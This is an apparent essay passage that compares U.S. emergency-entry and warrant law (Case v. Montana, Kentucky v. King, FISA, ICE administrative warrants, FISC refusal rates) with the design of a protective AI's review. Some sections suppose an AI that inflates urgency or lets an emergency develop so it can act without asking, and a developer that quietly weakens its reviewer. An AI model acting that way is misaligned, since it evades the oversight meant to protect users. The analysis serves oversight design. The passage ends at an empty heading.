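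The emergency also need not have been real, if it reasonably appeared to be. In *Michigan v. Fisher* (2009), officers found broken windows, blood on the hood of a damaged pickup, and a man inside the house screaming and throwing things. A Michigan court ruled against them. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on emergency aid exception to Fourth Amendment* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the state court had wrongly relied on a "hindsight determination that there was in fact no emergency" instead of asking how things had looked at the time. This is fair to officers, who cannot know what is behind a door before they enter. But the householder suffers the harm from every reasonable false alarm, and a monitoring system that runs all day in thousands of homes could produce many.

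### No general license to take care of people

Police officers do much work that has nothing to do with crime, such as helping stranded drivers and looking for missing people. Some lower courts had concluded that this "community caretaking" could justify entering a home even without an emergency. The theory would suit a protective AI well, since nearly everything it does is caretaking.

The theory failed in a case from Rhode Island. During an argument, Edward Caniglia put a handgun on the dining table and asked his wife to shoot him. She spent the night at a hotel, could not reach him in the morning, and asked the police to check on him. Caniglia met them on the porch and denied being suicidal. He agreed to go to a hospital for an evaluation, but only, he alleged, after the officers promised not to take his guns. After the ambulance left, the officers went into the house and took two guns.

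In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the police's caretaking role is not "an open-ended license" to enter homes. The officers had not claimed an emergency, which would have been hard to do with Caniglia on his way to the hospital. A good motive and a sensible-looking procedure were therefore not enough to justify entering without a warrant.

The justices were less sure about people who may need help but cannot ask for it. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts described an elderly woman who is never late. Her neighbors expect her for dinner at six, and by eight she has neither come nor answered the phone. Caniglia's lawyer said the police could not enter without a warrant even after 24 hours. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing separately, thought they could certainly enter in a similar case, in which an elderly man misses church and does not answer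 his phone all day and night. In his view, officers must show that there is a serious risk and that it is reasonable to act now, but not that harm is moments away.

Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that circumstances are exigent only when there is too little time to get a warrant, but magistrates do not typically issue warrants for checking on someone's health, so the police may have nobody to ask first. He suggested that states might create a procedure for such requests. A protective AI would have the same problem if its reviewers could approve only requests about fraud. It would have to treat every fall and missed dose of medicine as an emergency or ignore it.

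### The shooting of William Case

William Case, who lived in a small town in Montana, told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. He sounded erratic, and she assumed he had been drinking. He said he was going to get a note, and she heard a click like a gun being cocked. When she told him she would call the police, he said he would shoot them too. Then she heard a pop, followed by silence. She shouted his name, got no answer, called 911 and drove to his house.

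Three officers met her there. They knew that Case had a history of alcohol abuse and mental-health problems. He had once threatened suicide at the school where he worked, and another time he had apparently tried to make the police shoot him. The officers sent for their chief. While they waited, they knocked on the doors and yelled through an open window. With their flashlights they could see beer cans, an empty holster and a notepad that they took for the suicide note.

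About 40 minutes after they arrived, the officers went in with rifles and a ballistic shield, calling out as they moved through the house. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet upstairs. When an officer entered the room, Case threw open the closet curtain, holding a dark object that looked like a gun, and the officer shot him in the abdomen. Another officer gave him first aid, and he recovered in the hospital. The police found a handgun in a laundry basket next to where he had stood. The county charged Case with assaulting a police officer, and a jury convicted him.

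Case asked the courts to exclude all the evidence that resulted from the entry. He argued that officers need probable cause to believe that someone inside is in danger, a rule that three federal appeals courts had adopted in some form and at least three others had not. In *Case v. Montana* (January 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause gets its meaning from criminal investigations, in which judges have spent decades assessing how likely officers are to find evidence. Those decisions are little help in judging whether a man is bleeding upstairs. The test is still the one from *Brigham City*, and the officers met it because Case might already have shot himself or been about to.

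Kagan also criticized the Montana Supreme Court, which had upheld the entry, for using language close to "reasonable suspicion", the weaker standard for briefly stopping someone in the street. Emergency aid therefore requires more than reasonable suspicion, but she did not say how much more, or whether the standard is lower than probable cause or merely different from it. A police officer can work with a phrase like "objectively reasonable basis", but an engineer deciding when a fall detector may unlock the front door will need something more definite.

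The opinion is clearer about what officers may do after they enter. They may search only as far as they reasonably need to deal with the emergency and keep themselves safe. If the AI unlocks the client's door for an ambulance crew, the same limit would keep it from going through her bank letters while the crew treats her.

Case cited the officers' 40 minutes outside the house as a sign that they knew their own entry was the main danger. The Court answered that they had been waiting for the chief and working out how to protect themselves. Kagan did not ask whether they could have reached a judge in that time and, as Alito had pointed out, there was probably no suitable warrant to request. But 40 minutes is long enough to get a second opinion from someone other than the armed officers at the scene.

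### Help that makes things worse

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result, but warned that the arrival of armed officers can endanger a person in a mental-health crisis. She cited research finding that people with serious mental-health conditions are seven times more likely than the general population to be killed in encounters with police. A newspaper investigation counted 178 cases in two years in which officers shot and killed the people they had been called to help. She wrote that it may be more reasonable, before entering, to talk to the person by phone or from a distance, bring in family or friends, or call a trained negotiator or a mental-health professional.

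Sotomayor thought the case was closer than the Court's opinion implies. Case's threat and his history suggested that he was waiting for a confrontation, which would have made the entry itself the main risk to him. The click, the pop and the silence were evidence against this and, in her view, just barely justified going in.

Her warning applies directly to software that detects signs of suicidal intent in a person's messages. Calling the police may look like the cautious choice because it hands the decision to humans, but a call brought the officers to Case's house. A protective act can increase the harm, in which case the share of harm it averts is negative in the threshold formula. A reviewer with some clinical training might recognize this risk when a system designed to detect danger would not.

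### What a private rescuer may do

Justice Neil Gorsuch grounded the exception in the common law rather than in whatever five justices happen to find reasonable. The common law has long allowed a private citizen to enter someone else's property to prevent serious physical harm. The rescuer's judgment must be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. In Gorsuch's account, police officers have the same privilege.

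This matters for a private company's AI because the Fourth Amendment does not bind it, while the common-law rule already applies to private rescuers. That rule, however, concerns trespass on property and does not cover reading messages. It also allows the rescuer to do only what a reasonable person would think necessary. In the version that Gorsuch quotes from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American common law, the rescuer loses the privilege if they have reason to know that the person being helped does not want the help.

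Case had made it fairly clear that he did not want the police in his house, and Gorsuch does not explain how the limit applies to him. Perhaps a refusal from a suicidal and apparently drunk man should count for less than one from a sober man. The client with the new payee has a stronger claim to be left alone. She told the system that the payments were a family matter, and a rescuer following the common law would have to treat that as a refusal unless there was some reason to doubt her competence.

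Gorsuch also mentions a 1772 case about confining someone in a madhouse for two months, in which Lord Mansfield wanted the necessity "manifestly proved". Gorsuch is not surprised that the common law required much more to excuse a serious loss of liberty than to excuse a trespass. An emergency rule for AI could be graded in the same way, letting the system call a neighbor on slight evidence but requiring very strong evidence before it locked a confused client inside her home.

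### Emergencies that the applicant creates

Officers in Lexington, Kentucky, were chasing a drug dealer through an apartment building when they lost sight of him. They smelled marijuana at one of two doors, banged on it as loudly as they could and shouted that they were the police. They heard movement inside, concluded that someone was about to destroy evidence, and kicked the door in. They found Hollis King, his girlfriend, a guest and some drugs, but the dealer was in the other apartment.

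In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that police may rely on an emergency they caused to enter a home without a warrant, as long as they did not cause it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. The officers in the case had caused the emergency, if there was one, by knocking on the door. This was lawful because anyone may knock on a door, and the people inside may decline to open it.

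The Court rejected several stricter tests that lower courts had used. Some courts had considered whether officers acted in bad faith to avoid getting a warrant, but the Court would not make the result depend on an officer's state of mind. Others had considered whether officers could have foreseen that a knock would make people destroy evidence. Alito, who wrote the opinion, thought that test too unpredictable for officers who have to make split-second decisions. He also declined to penalize officers for not applying for a warrant as soon as they had probable cause, since they might want to talk to the occupants first or collect more evidence for a stronger application.

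Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, wrote that officers could now "knock, listen, then break the door down" even when they had plenty of time to get a warrant. She thought the urgency must already exist when the police arrive. Nothing suggested that the people in the apartment were worried about the police before the knock, and officers could have guarded the door while a colleague went to a magistrate. She compared the case to *Johnson*, the opium case, in which the detective also heard shuffling after he knocked. The majority replied that in *Johnson* the government had never claimed that anyone was about to destroy evidence.

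NC Criminal Law's *Kentucky v. King and the Officer-Created Exigency Doctrine* (2011) said the day after the decision that it "eviscerates" the rule against emergencies that police create themselves. But the Court had only assumed that there was an emergency, and the Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) suggested that the old worries might now lead courts to be stricter about what counts as one. Kentucky's highest court did roughly that in 2012, when it ruled for King again after deciding that the sound of people moving about did not show that they were destroying anything.

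### Faster warrants leave fewer emergencies

Whether there is time to ask depends partly on how long an answer takes. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a suspected drunk driver refused a breath test, and the officer took him to a hospital and had a technician draw his blood without trying to get a warrant. The state argued that every such case is an emergency, because the body steadily removes alcohol from the blood. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that some drunk-driving cases are emergencies, but that courts must look at the circumstances of each, including how quickly the police could have reached a judge.

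Roberts noted in a separate opinion that judges in Utah had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes, and that judges in Kansas had returned them by email in under fifteen. An officer who must drive a suspect to the hospital anyway can often get a decision on a warrant on the way. In 2019 four justices were more willing to let police act without a warrant when the driver is unconscious, reasoning that officers at such a scene usually have other urgent things to do.

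An AI can write an application in seconds and send it while it does something else, so almost all of the delay will come from the reviewer. A company that wants its system to be able to claim emergencies could create them by employing too few reviewers. A rule based on *McNeely* would therefore have to consider how long a reasonable review service would take, not how long the company's own service takes.

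### Approval within days

Intelligence law offers a compromise between asking first and not asking at all. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it can wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorize the wiretap alone but must tell a judge at the time. The U.S. Code then requires an application for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days. The usual rules on minimizing what agents collect and keep still apply. Without an order, the surveillance must end when the agents have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

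The consequences of a refusal are probably the most important part of these emergency rules. PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, a summary of the statutes, describes a parallel rule for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. If no order follows, the government may not use the results in court or share them among its agencies. For emergency wiretaps, the statute also provides for notice to the Americans named in a failed application, though a judge can postpone it. These rules make officials less tempted to call something an emergency in the hope that a good result will excuse it.

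The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, agents can get what they need from an emergency wiretap long before a judge considers it, because Congress has extended the Attorney General's deadline from 24 hours to 72 and then to seven days. The European Union allows only 24 hours for some urgent police uses of AI. Second, hindsight can distort the judge's decision, as it distorts review after a search, because a judge who rules after five days of listening may know what the agents heard.

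An AI could avoid most of the second problem by writing down its grounds before it acts and sending them to a server it cannot alter. The reviewer would then judge the act on that record alone, before learning what the AI found. A language model could do this in a few seconds, whereas a police officer running toward a scream cannot stop to write.

### The exigent letters

Approval after the fact works only if somebody insists on it. Between 2003 and 2006, an FBI unit that analyzed telephone records sent more than 700 "exigent letters" to three telephone companies. Some of the companies' employees worked in the unit's offices. In a typical letter, the unit requested a customer's calling records, citing exigent circumstances, and said that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors, who would serve them later.

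In January 2010 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that many of these letters did not concern an emergency and that the statement about subpoenas was generally untrue. Over time, agents also began asking for records by email, telephone and sticky note. In what the unit called "sneak peeks", company employees looked up a number and told agents what the records contained without receiving any legal document. In one leak investigation, agents used an exigent letter to get the phone records of newspaper reporters. The FBI later issued blanket demands to cover records it already had, and these were also improper.

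The intelligence statute requires the surveillance to stop unless a judge approves it within the seven days. No one outside the FBI enforced the letters' promise of a subpoena, and the FBI did not have to return the records if none came. The telephone companies could have insisted on one, but their employees sat beside the agents and dealt with them every day. The letters were also convenient, because claiming an emergency on a form is quicker than proving one in an application. People who can do either will tend to use the form for ordinary work. A protective AI with an "emergency" option and no externally enforced deadline would have the same incentive if its developers reward it for preventing harm quickly.

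### What ten minutes cost

Whether to wait for review is partly a calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI thinks there is an even chance (*p* = 0.5) that the harm it fears is real. If the harm is real, acting in time prevents a loss of 50. If it is not, acting is a wrongful intrusion that causes a loss of 10. A reviewer takes 10 minutes, stops half of the wrongful acts and approves all the justified ones.

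Without a reviewer, wrongful acts cause an average harm of 0.5 × 10 = 5 per case. The reviewer prevents half of that, so the value of review is 2.5 per case. The intrusion also causes harm in justified cases, but that harm is the same with or without a reviewer, so it does not affect the comparison.

The harm may happen while the AI waits for review. If the harm is real and equally likely to happen at any minute in the next 24 hours, the chance that it happens in the first 10 minutes is 10/1,440. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 50 × 10/1,440, or about 0.17, far less than 2.5. If the harm will happen within the hour, the chance is 10/60 and the expected loss is about 4.2, so the AI should act first.

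In general, let *B* be the averted harm, *W* the cost of a wrongful act, *s* the share of wrongful acts that the reviewer stops, *t* the time the reviewer takes and *T* the period in which the harm could fall. Asking first is better when

(1 − *p*) × *s* × *W* > *p* × *B* × *t* / *T*

With the figures above, this holds whenever *T* is more than ten times *t*, so a reviewer who takes 10 minutes is worth waiting for if the danger is spread over more than 100 minutes. The table also shows the effect of a reviewer who is just as careful but takes only 2 minutes.

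| Harm could fall within | Cost of a 10-minute wait | Net gain from asking | Net gain with a 2-minute reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.17 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 minutes | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 4.2 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 15 minutes | 16.7 | −14.2 | −0.8 |

This is the reasoning of *McNeely* in numbers. With the faster reviewer, a danger spread over an hour is no longer an emergency.

The quality of the review matters as much as its speed. A reviewer who stops only one wrongful act in fifty adds 0.1, which is less than the loss from waiting, even when the danger is spread over a whole day. A reviewer who mistakenly refuses one justified request in ten loses 2.5, which cancels the entire benefit. The calculation does not count any weak requests that the system drops because it expects a refusal, which would add to the benefit of review.

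Strong evidence makes waiting less attractive. At *p* = 0.9, review is worth only 0.5, and the expected loss from waiting is 7.5 if the harm will occur within the hour. At *p* = 0.1, review is worth 4.5 and the expected loss from the same wait is about 0.8. A system that is unsure whether anything is wrong should therefore usually ask, even when time seems short. This reasoning assumes that the harm happens at a single moment, so it doesn't fit every emergency. If Case had been lying upstairs with a bullet wound, his chances would have been getting worse throughout the 40 minutes.

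### When the AI decides what is an emergency

The applicant supplies every figure in the calculation except the reviewer's speed and accuracy. An AI that estimates 90 minutes when a more careful one would estimate 110 gets to act without asking first. Justice Jackson's officer in pursuit of a culprit has a stake in how he judges the time left as well as the evidence. A system whose developers grade it on prevented losses may learn to overestimate urgency, even if nobody intended that.

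The AI could also let an emergency develop. The client's payments began two months ago. If the AI says nothing until she is about to send the next one, it will truthfully report that there is no time to ask. Under *King* that would be acceptable, because watching and waiting breaks no rule. Ginsburg's rule suits an AI better, and Alito's main objections to stricter tests are much weaker here. He worried about people making split-second decisions and about courts guessing later what those people had foreseen. An AI can log what it predicted and when, so a reviewer can check whether it had a reasonable chance to ask earlier.

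Under such a rule, a system that loses its emergency powers by waiting will apply for approval as soon as it suspects anything, and reviewers will receive many weak requests. One remedy is conditional approval. American magistrates already issue anticipatory warrants, which take effect only if a stated event occurs. A reviewer could similarly authorize the AI in November to hold any payment above $3,000 to the new payee, so the system would not have to claim an emergency in December.

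The AI can often also create time for review. Ginsburg wanted officers to guard the door while someone went to the magistrate. Similarly, the AI could delay the payment for a few hours while a reviewer considers whether it may read her messages. Once the money is no longer about to leave, the AI has no urgent reason to read them. An emergency rule could require the AI to take the mildest step that removes the urgency and leave everything else to the reviewer.

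For dangers to life there may be no such step, and it makes sense to let the AI call an ambulance at once when a client has collapsed. Whoever writes the rules can list such emergencies in advance instead of leaving the AI to interpret the word "emergency". They should also expect errors to add up. If a company has 100,000 clients and its AI wrongly sees an emergency once in ten years for each of them, it will carry out about 27 mistaken intrusions a day. An outsider who receives every emergency claim within a day can notice these errors and withdraw the AI's power to act first.

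## Who counts as an independent reviewer?

Asking an outsider for approval restrains an applicant only if the outsider is free to refuse. In the 1948 opium case, the U.S. Supreme Court required a "neutral and detached" magistrate but did not have to decide who qualified, because the officers had not asked anyone for approval. The Court settled most of that question in four cases in the 1970s, each about whether a particular official could issue warrants.

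### Four officials who signed warrants

New Hampshire's attorney general issued a search warrant in a murder investigation he was leading. State law allowed this because he was also a justice of the peace. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court held the warrant invalid, reasoning that prosecutors and police "simply cannot be asked to maintain the requisite neutrality" in their own investigations. The ruling did not depend on any bad faith on his part.

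In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), an unsalaried justice of the peace received a fee for each warrant issued and nothing for denying an application. The Court held that someone paid this way is not detached enough to issue warrants.

In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a justice of the peace signed an open-ended warrant for obscene materials, joined the search, and decided on the spot which items the police could take. The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement. Ruling on each item may have let the justice supervise the officers more closely, but he was also helping to conduct the search, so he was no longer independent of it.

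In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court allowed clerks of Tampa's municipal court to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The clerks worked under judges, not the police, and the Court thought them capable of judging such simple cases. It had earlier approved warrants from federal commissioners, many of whom were not lawyers and none of whom had secure tenure or a guaranteed salary. But the Court left open whether a state could give this power to someone entirely outside the courts, where most possible reviewers of an AI would be.

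FindLaw derives two tests from these cases: the issuer must be neutral and detached, and must be capable of determining probable cause. For judging reviewers of an AI, it helps to divide them into four:

- The reviewer has no stake in the answer.
- The reviewer takes no part in the operation.
- The reviewer is competent to judge this kind of request.
- The reviewer has the power to refuse, and a refusal stops the act.

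The power to refuse comes more from the rule in *Gates* that a magistrate may not simply ratify the applicant's conclusions than from any of the four cases.

### Warrants that immigration officers sign

A current dispute about immigration arrests depends on these tests. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, arrests people on administrative warrants. In immigration law, agency officials sign these warrants. (Safety inspectors use the same term for a judge's order.) When the government has ordered someone deported, the warrant is Form I-205, which an ICE supervisor signs on behalf of the local field office director.

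ICE used to teach its officers that these forms did not let them enter a home without consent. On May 12, 2025, its acting director, Todd Lyons, signed a memo reversing this. According to CBS News' *Internal memo authorizes ICE to enter homes without judicial warrants*, Lyons wrote that the department's lawyers had recently found nothing in the Constitution or immigration law to prohibit such entries. Officers had to come between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., knock, and identify themselves. If the person refused them entry, they could use "necessary and reasonable" force.

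Whistleblowers told Congress that supervisors showed the memo only to selected employees, who had to read it and hand it straight back. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE's Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that new agents learned the policy by word of mouth, although the department's written training materials still contradicted it. The public found out about the memo on January 21, 2026.

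Ten days earlier, Garrison Gibson had refused to let ICE agents into his Minneapolis home, and they broke the door with a battering ram and arrested him. In the ACLU of DC's press release *Immigrants and U.S. Citizens Sue DHS over Unconstitutional "Home Entry" Policy* (2026), his wife, Teyana Gibson Brown, says the agents pointed guns at the family and endangered her nine-year-old daughter. Federal judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the agents had violated the Constitution by entering without consent or a warrant from a judge, according to Particle.news' *Judge Rules ICE Violated Fourth Amendment in Minneapolis Home Entry*.

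### The government's defense

The department's spokeswoman answered that everyone the memo covered had already received due process and a final deportation order from an immigration judge. This argument has some merit, because police make part of the decision even with an ordinary arrest warrant. Under *Payton v. New York* (1980), a judge's arrest warrant lets officers enter the suspect's home if they have reason to believe the suspect is there, and the officers decide that for themselves. If the deportation order counted as the neutral decision, Form I-205 would only be the paperwork for carrying it out.

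Treating an immigration judge's deportation order as independent authorization for an arrest has two problems. First, immigration judges work for the executive branch, as ICE does. Second, the order establishes that the government may remove someone, not that officers should arrest that person now. Nash (2026), in *DHS's Flawed Defense of Home Invasion Based on Administrative Warrants*, points out that people often stay in the country after such an order with the agency's permission. Enforcement officers still choose whom to arrest and when.

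The department also relies on *Abel v. United States* (1960), in which immigration officers arrested a suspected spy in his hotel room on an administrative warrant. The Supreme Court remarked that history strongly supported such arrests, but it didn't decide whether the warrant satisfied the Fourth Amendment because Abel had given up that argument in the lower courts. Nash, a law professor who once worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, also disputes the history. Early state expulsion laws required warrants from magistrates or similar tribunals, and for decades under federal law only a cabinet secretary could authorize these arrests. When officers arrested Abel in 1957, the heads of about 33 districts had that power. Today the regulations give it to 52 categories of officer and let the department add more.

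Lyons also pointed the Senate to *United States v. Lucas* (2007), a case about entering a home to catch an escaped prisoner. The department compares people who have stayed after a deportation order to such fugitives. The comparison is weak for anyone who has stayed with permission, and a majority of the court did not support the opinion in *Lucas*.

Kerr (2026), in *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest*, tentatively concludes that the policy is probably unlawful but not frivolous. *Coolidge*, *Shadwick* and *Payton*, all decided after *Abel*, treat a warrant as a check by judges on the executive, and Kerr finds it out of place for the executive to provide that check on itself. In 2021 a Texas trial judge read *Abel* as allowing entry, but the officers in that case had stayed outside the man's trailer, and the appeals court did not decide the question.

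Whatever the courts decide, Form I-205 fails the first two tests, because the supervisor who signs it works for the agency that wants the arrest and may help direct it. Nash reports that supervisors have handed out pre-signed blank forms and that ICE has relied on warrants dated after the arrest, but she gives no figures for how often this happens. A recent case shows how little such a signature can add. Manríquez (2026), in *Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants*, describes officers in Brooklyn who were carrying a photograph of someone else when they stopped a man in August. They wrote a warrant in his name thirteen minutes later. In October a judge ordered his release, ruling that ICE had no power to arrest him before it filed charges with an immigration court.

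### Where the lawsuits stand

ICE has stopped the home entries for now. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agents Told to Use Judicial Warrants for Home Entry* (2026) reported that officers had received verbal instructions several weeks earlier to stop. Mullin (2026), the new Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote to a senator on May 8 that he had paused the practice while he assessed the policy, but that ICE had not rescinded the memo.

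Community groups and six individuals, including Gibson and his wife, have asked courts to set the memo aside. The groups sued in Boston in January, and the individuals sued in Washington in April. The government asked both judges for a three-month delay because of the pause, and both refused. The Washington judge, Tanya Chutkan, wrote that she could only speculate from Mullin's letter about how the pause worked and when his review would end, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gibson Brown v. Mullin* (2026). The government then moved to dismiss both cases. In Boston, it argues that the policy has not harmed the groups themselves, according to Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury*.

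The docket in *Greater Boston Latino Network v. Noem* (Pollard, 2026) lists a November 23 hearing on both sides' motions. It showed no ruling on the memo as of October 29, and the Washington docket showed none as of mid-September. Bryan's ruling concerned a single entry. The memo therefore remained in place, though it was paused and Mullin could end the pause.

People whose homes ICE enters unlawfully may get no compensation either. Kerr explains that the Supreme Court has steadily narrowed the right to sue federal officers for violating the Constitution. In 2019 an appeals court dismissed damages claims by nine men in Virginia who alleged that ICE agents had entered their homes illegally. Without a remedy afterwards, these households' protection depends almost entirely on who has to approve the entry beforehand.

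The memo also shows that an applicant can weaken review without abolishing it. ICE still required a signature, but its own department's lawyers decided whose signature was enough, and for eight months hardly anyone outside knew. An AI company could do the same by changing the setting for where its system sends requests. Any rule about reviewers should therefore be public, and someone other than the company should have to approve any change to it.

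### Hearing only one side

Because warrant decisions are *ex parte*, even a perfectly independent magistrate has nobody to point out a missing fact or suggest an innocent explanation.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules in secret, but it can partly remedy this by appointing outside lawyers as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. It must do so when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate, and it may do so in any other case. In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to the court's review of a large program for collecting foreigners' communications, where the court can also decline if an appointment would cause undue delay.

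The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of outside lawyers, involving five people, in 2024. The court received 352 applications that year, not counting applications for the large program, the number of which is secret. Even if each appointment had concerned a different one of the 352, the court would have considered about 98 percent of them without an outside lawyer. The duty to appoint one also concerns questions of law. If an ordinary application omits a fact that would clear the target but raises no new legal question, the court doesn't have to appoint a lawyer who might notice the omission.

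An AI's reviewer could hear the other side much more often. Police do not warn suspects about a search, because suspects might hide the evidence. The elderly client is not a suspect, and telling her that the AI wants to read her messages would usually do no harm. The reviewer could ask her why she objects. Where a warning would be dangerous, perhaps because a swindler reads her phone, someone else could argue her side. A second AI model could do this for every request at little cost. An advocate does not have to be neutral, so a model that would make a poor reviewer may still be useful as one.

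### Who could review an AI?

The table applies the four tests to five candidates for deciding the request to read the client's messages.

| Reviewer | No stake | No part in the operation | Competence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Fails | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| The developer's staff | Fails | Passes only if separate from the team that runs the system | Passes | Doubtful |
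| A separate company | Fails if the developer can replace it | Passes | Passes | Depends on the contract |
| A public body | Passes, unless its superiors judge it by fraud prevented | Passes | Needs trained staff | Passes if the law makes its refusals binding |
| A second model from the same developer | Fails | Passes if it only reviews | Partly passes | Passes if it controls access |

The user in this example is the client, and the AI should ask her first. If she freely agrees, the AI may not need a reviewer for her side of the conversation, though the people who write to her have not agreed. But her consent is different from independent review, because she cannot be neutral about a fraud in which she may be the victim, especially if a swindler is telling her what to say. She has already said that the payments are a family matter, so the AI is asking the reviewer to override her. A daughter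 who set up the system would be no more neutral if she expects to inherit the money.

The developer's staff, much like the ICE supervisor, have a reason to approve. If the client loses her savings, the company may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas an unnecessary look at her messages will probably go unnoticed. A separate review department with its own budget would reduce the pressure to approve, and under *Shadwick* its members would not need a judge's job security. But they would still answer to the applicant, unlike the clerks in Tampa, who answered to judges.

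A separate company hired to review requests would still be paid by the developer. Paying the same fee for a refusal as for an approval, the obvious lesson of *Connally*, is not enough if the developer can take its business elsewhere. Suppose the company earns $2 for each of 1,000 requests a day. No single answer affects its fee, but the contract is worth $730,000 a year, and a reputation for refusing could cost it all of that. An outside authority could instead assign requests to approved companies at random and pay them from a charge on all developers.

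A public body comes closest to passing all four tests. Britain and the Netherlands already use such bodies to review surveillance. But a public body can still be biased. A fraud agency whose budget depends on preventing losses would have the same bias as the company, much as Lord Halifax had a stake in the searches he authorized. The body would also receive private details about many people, so the law would have to stop it from passing those details to the police. It would need staff who understand both fraud and the AI's evidence, and it would probably be slow.

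A second model from the same developer has no salary to protect, but the developer could retrain it if it refused too often. It may also make the same mistakes as the AI requesting authorization. Suppose the AI makes 100 mistaken requests, and a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the AI's would stop 80 of them. If the second model makes the same mistake as the AI in 60 cases, it will approve those 60. If it stops 80 percent of the other 40, it will stop only 32 in total. A model from another developer might do better, although the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

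The second model can at least have real power to refuse. If it holds the only key to the client's messages, the AI cannot open them without its approval. A human reviewer who held the key would have the same power. In either case, the design works only if the developer cannot issue another key.

### What the faster reviewers offer

A less independent reviewer can still be the better choice when time is short. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a danger is as likely to be real as not, acting in time prevents 50 units of harm, and a wrongful intrusion causes 10. Suppose also that a public body takes 30 minutes and stops 80 percent of wrongful acts, while the second model takes five seconds and stops 32 percent. Both approve every justified request.

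| Harm could fall within | Net gain from asking the public body | Net gain from asking the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 hours | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 hour | −8.5 | 1.6 |

The public body is the better reviewer when more than about five hours are available, and the second model is better when there is less time. The second model's check is quick enough that the AI could request it even in most emergencies. The developer's staff would fall between the two, since a person on call can answer within minutes and may notice something that both models miss.

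A company could use both reviewers by sending every request to the second model immediately and forwarding the ones it approves to the public body. If the harm could happen within five hours, the AI would act on the model's approval, and the public body would check the decision afterwards. Otherwise the AI would wait for the public body's decision, as it could in the client's case once it had put a hold on her next payment.

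## How often do magistrates and surveillance courts refuse?

American magistrates and surveillance judges approve almost every request. A reviewer can do this and still be independent, competent and free to refuse. The exact approval rate depends on what counts as a request and what counts as a refusal, so two offices can honestly publish very different rates for the same court in the same year.

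### How a request reaches the surveillance court

The Keith case of 1972 left open whether the government needed a judge's approval to spy on foreign powers and their agents. In 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies. On the committee's recommendation, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, which created the FISC to hear the government's requests.

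ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, describes the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as eleven federal trial judges whom the Chief Justice selects for seven-year terms. One judge decides each request. To approve it, the judge must find probable cause that the government's target is either a foreign power or its agent, and that this target uses, or will soon use, the telephone, account or premises the government wants to monitor. The judge does not have to find that anyone has committed a crime.

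The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's own lawyers read the draft and usually have questions. The government can then add facts, narrow the request or drop it. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final application, and the judge grants, changes or refuses the order. After a refusal, the government may not take the same application to another judge on the court. It can appeal to a separate Court of Review, which it first did in 2002.

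Under a 2024 law, every application must now include a certificate that it is accurate and complete, along with any information the government knows of that might clear the target. A request to extend surveillance of an American must generally go back to the judge who approved it. The government must also report every violation it identifies to the court, which can limit or end surveillance in response.

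### Twelve refusals in 34 years

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused no applications from 1979 through 2002. It refused four in 2003, then partly granted all four after the government resubmitted them. By the end of 2012 it had approved 33,942 applications and refused 12, or about one refusal for every 2,800 approvals.

The judges also modified 79 orders in 2003, after modifying only eight in the previous 24 years. In May 2002 the court had complained that the FBI and the Justice Department gave it wrong information in more than 75 applications. That may have made the judges more careful, though nobody has established a connection.

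In 2013 Reggie Walton, the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, responded to critics who called the court a rubber stamp. He said the official statistics covered only final applications and did not show that the government had altered or withdrawn many applications, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. The court began its own tally that summer and found that, from July through September, the government had revised 24.4 percent of its requests in response to the court's questions.

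In June 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act made permanent a fuller count of requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must now publish how many requests the court receives, grants, modifies and denies, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts a denial if the government drops a draft request because the court has warned that it would not approve it. The older statistics left out such drafts, so figures from before and after 2015 are not directly comparable.

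The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied a record 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, out of 1,614, after only 21 rejections in roughly forty years. This comparison exaggerates how much stricter the court became, because statistics from before the broader count began do not show how many drafts the government abandoned. Nine of the 21 rejections also appear to date from 2015 and 2016, when the broader count was already in use.

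The newspaper gave the court's approval rate for 2017 as 71 percent, but the judges denied less than 5 percent of requests in full or in part. They must have approved most of the rest with changes.

### Two counts of 2025

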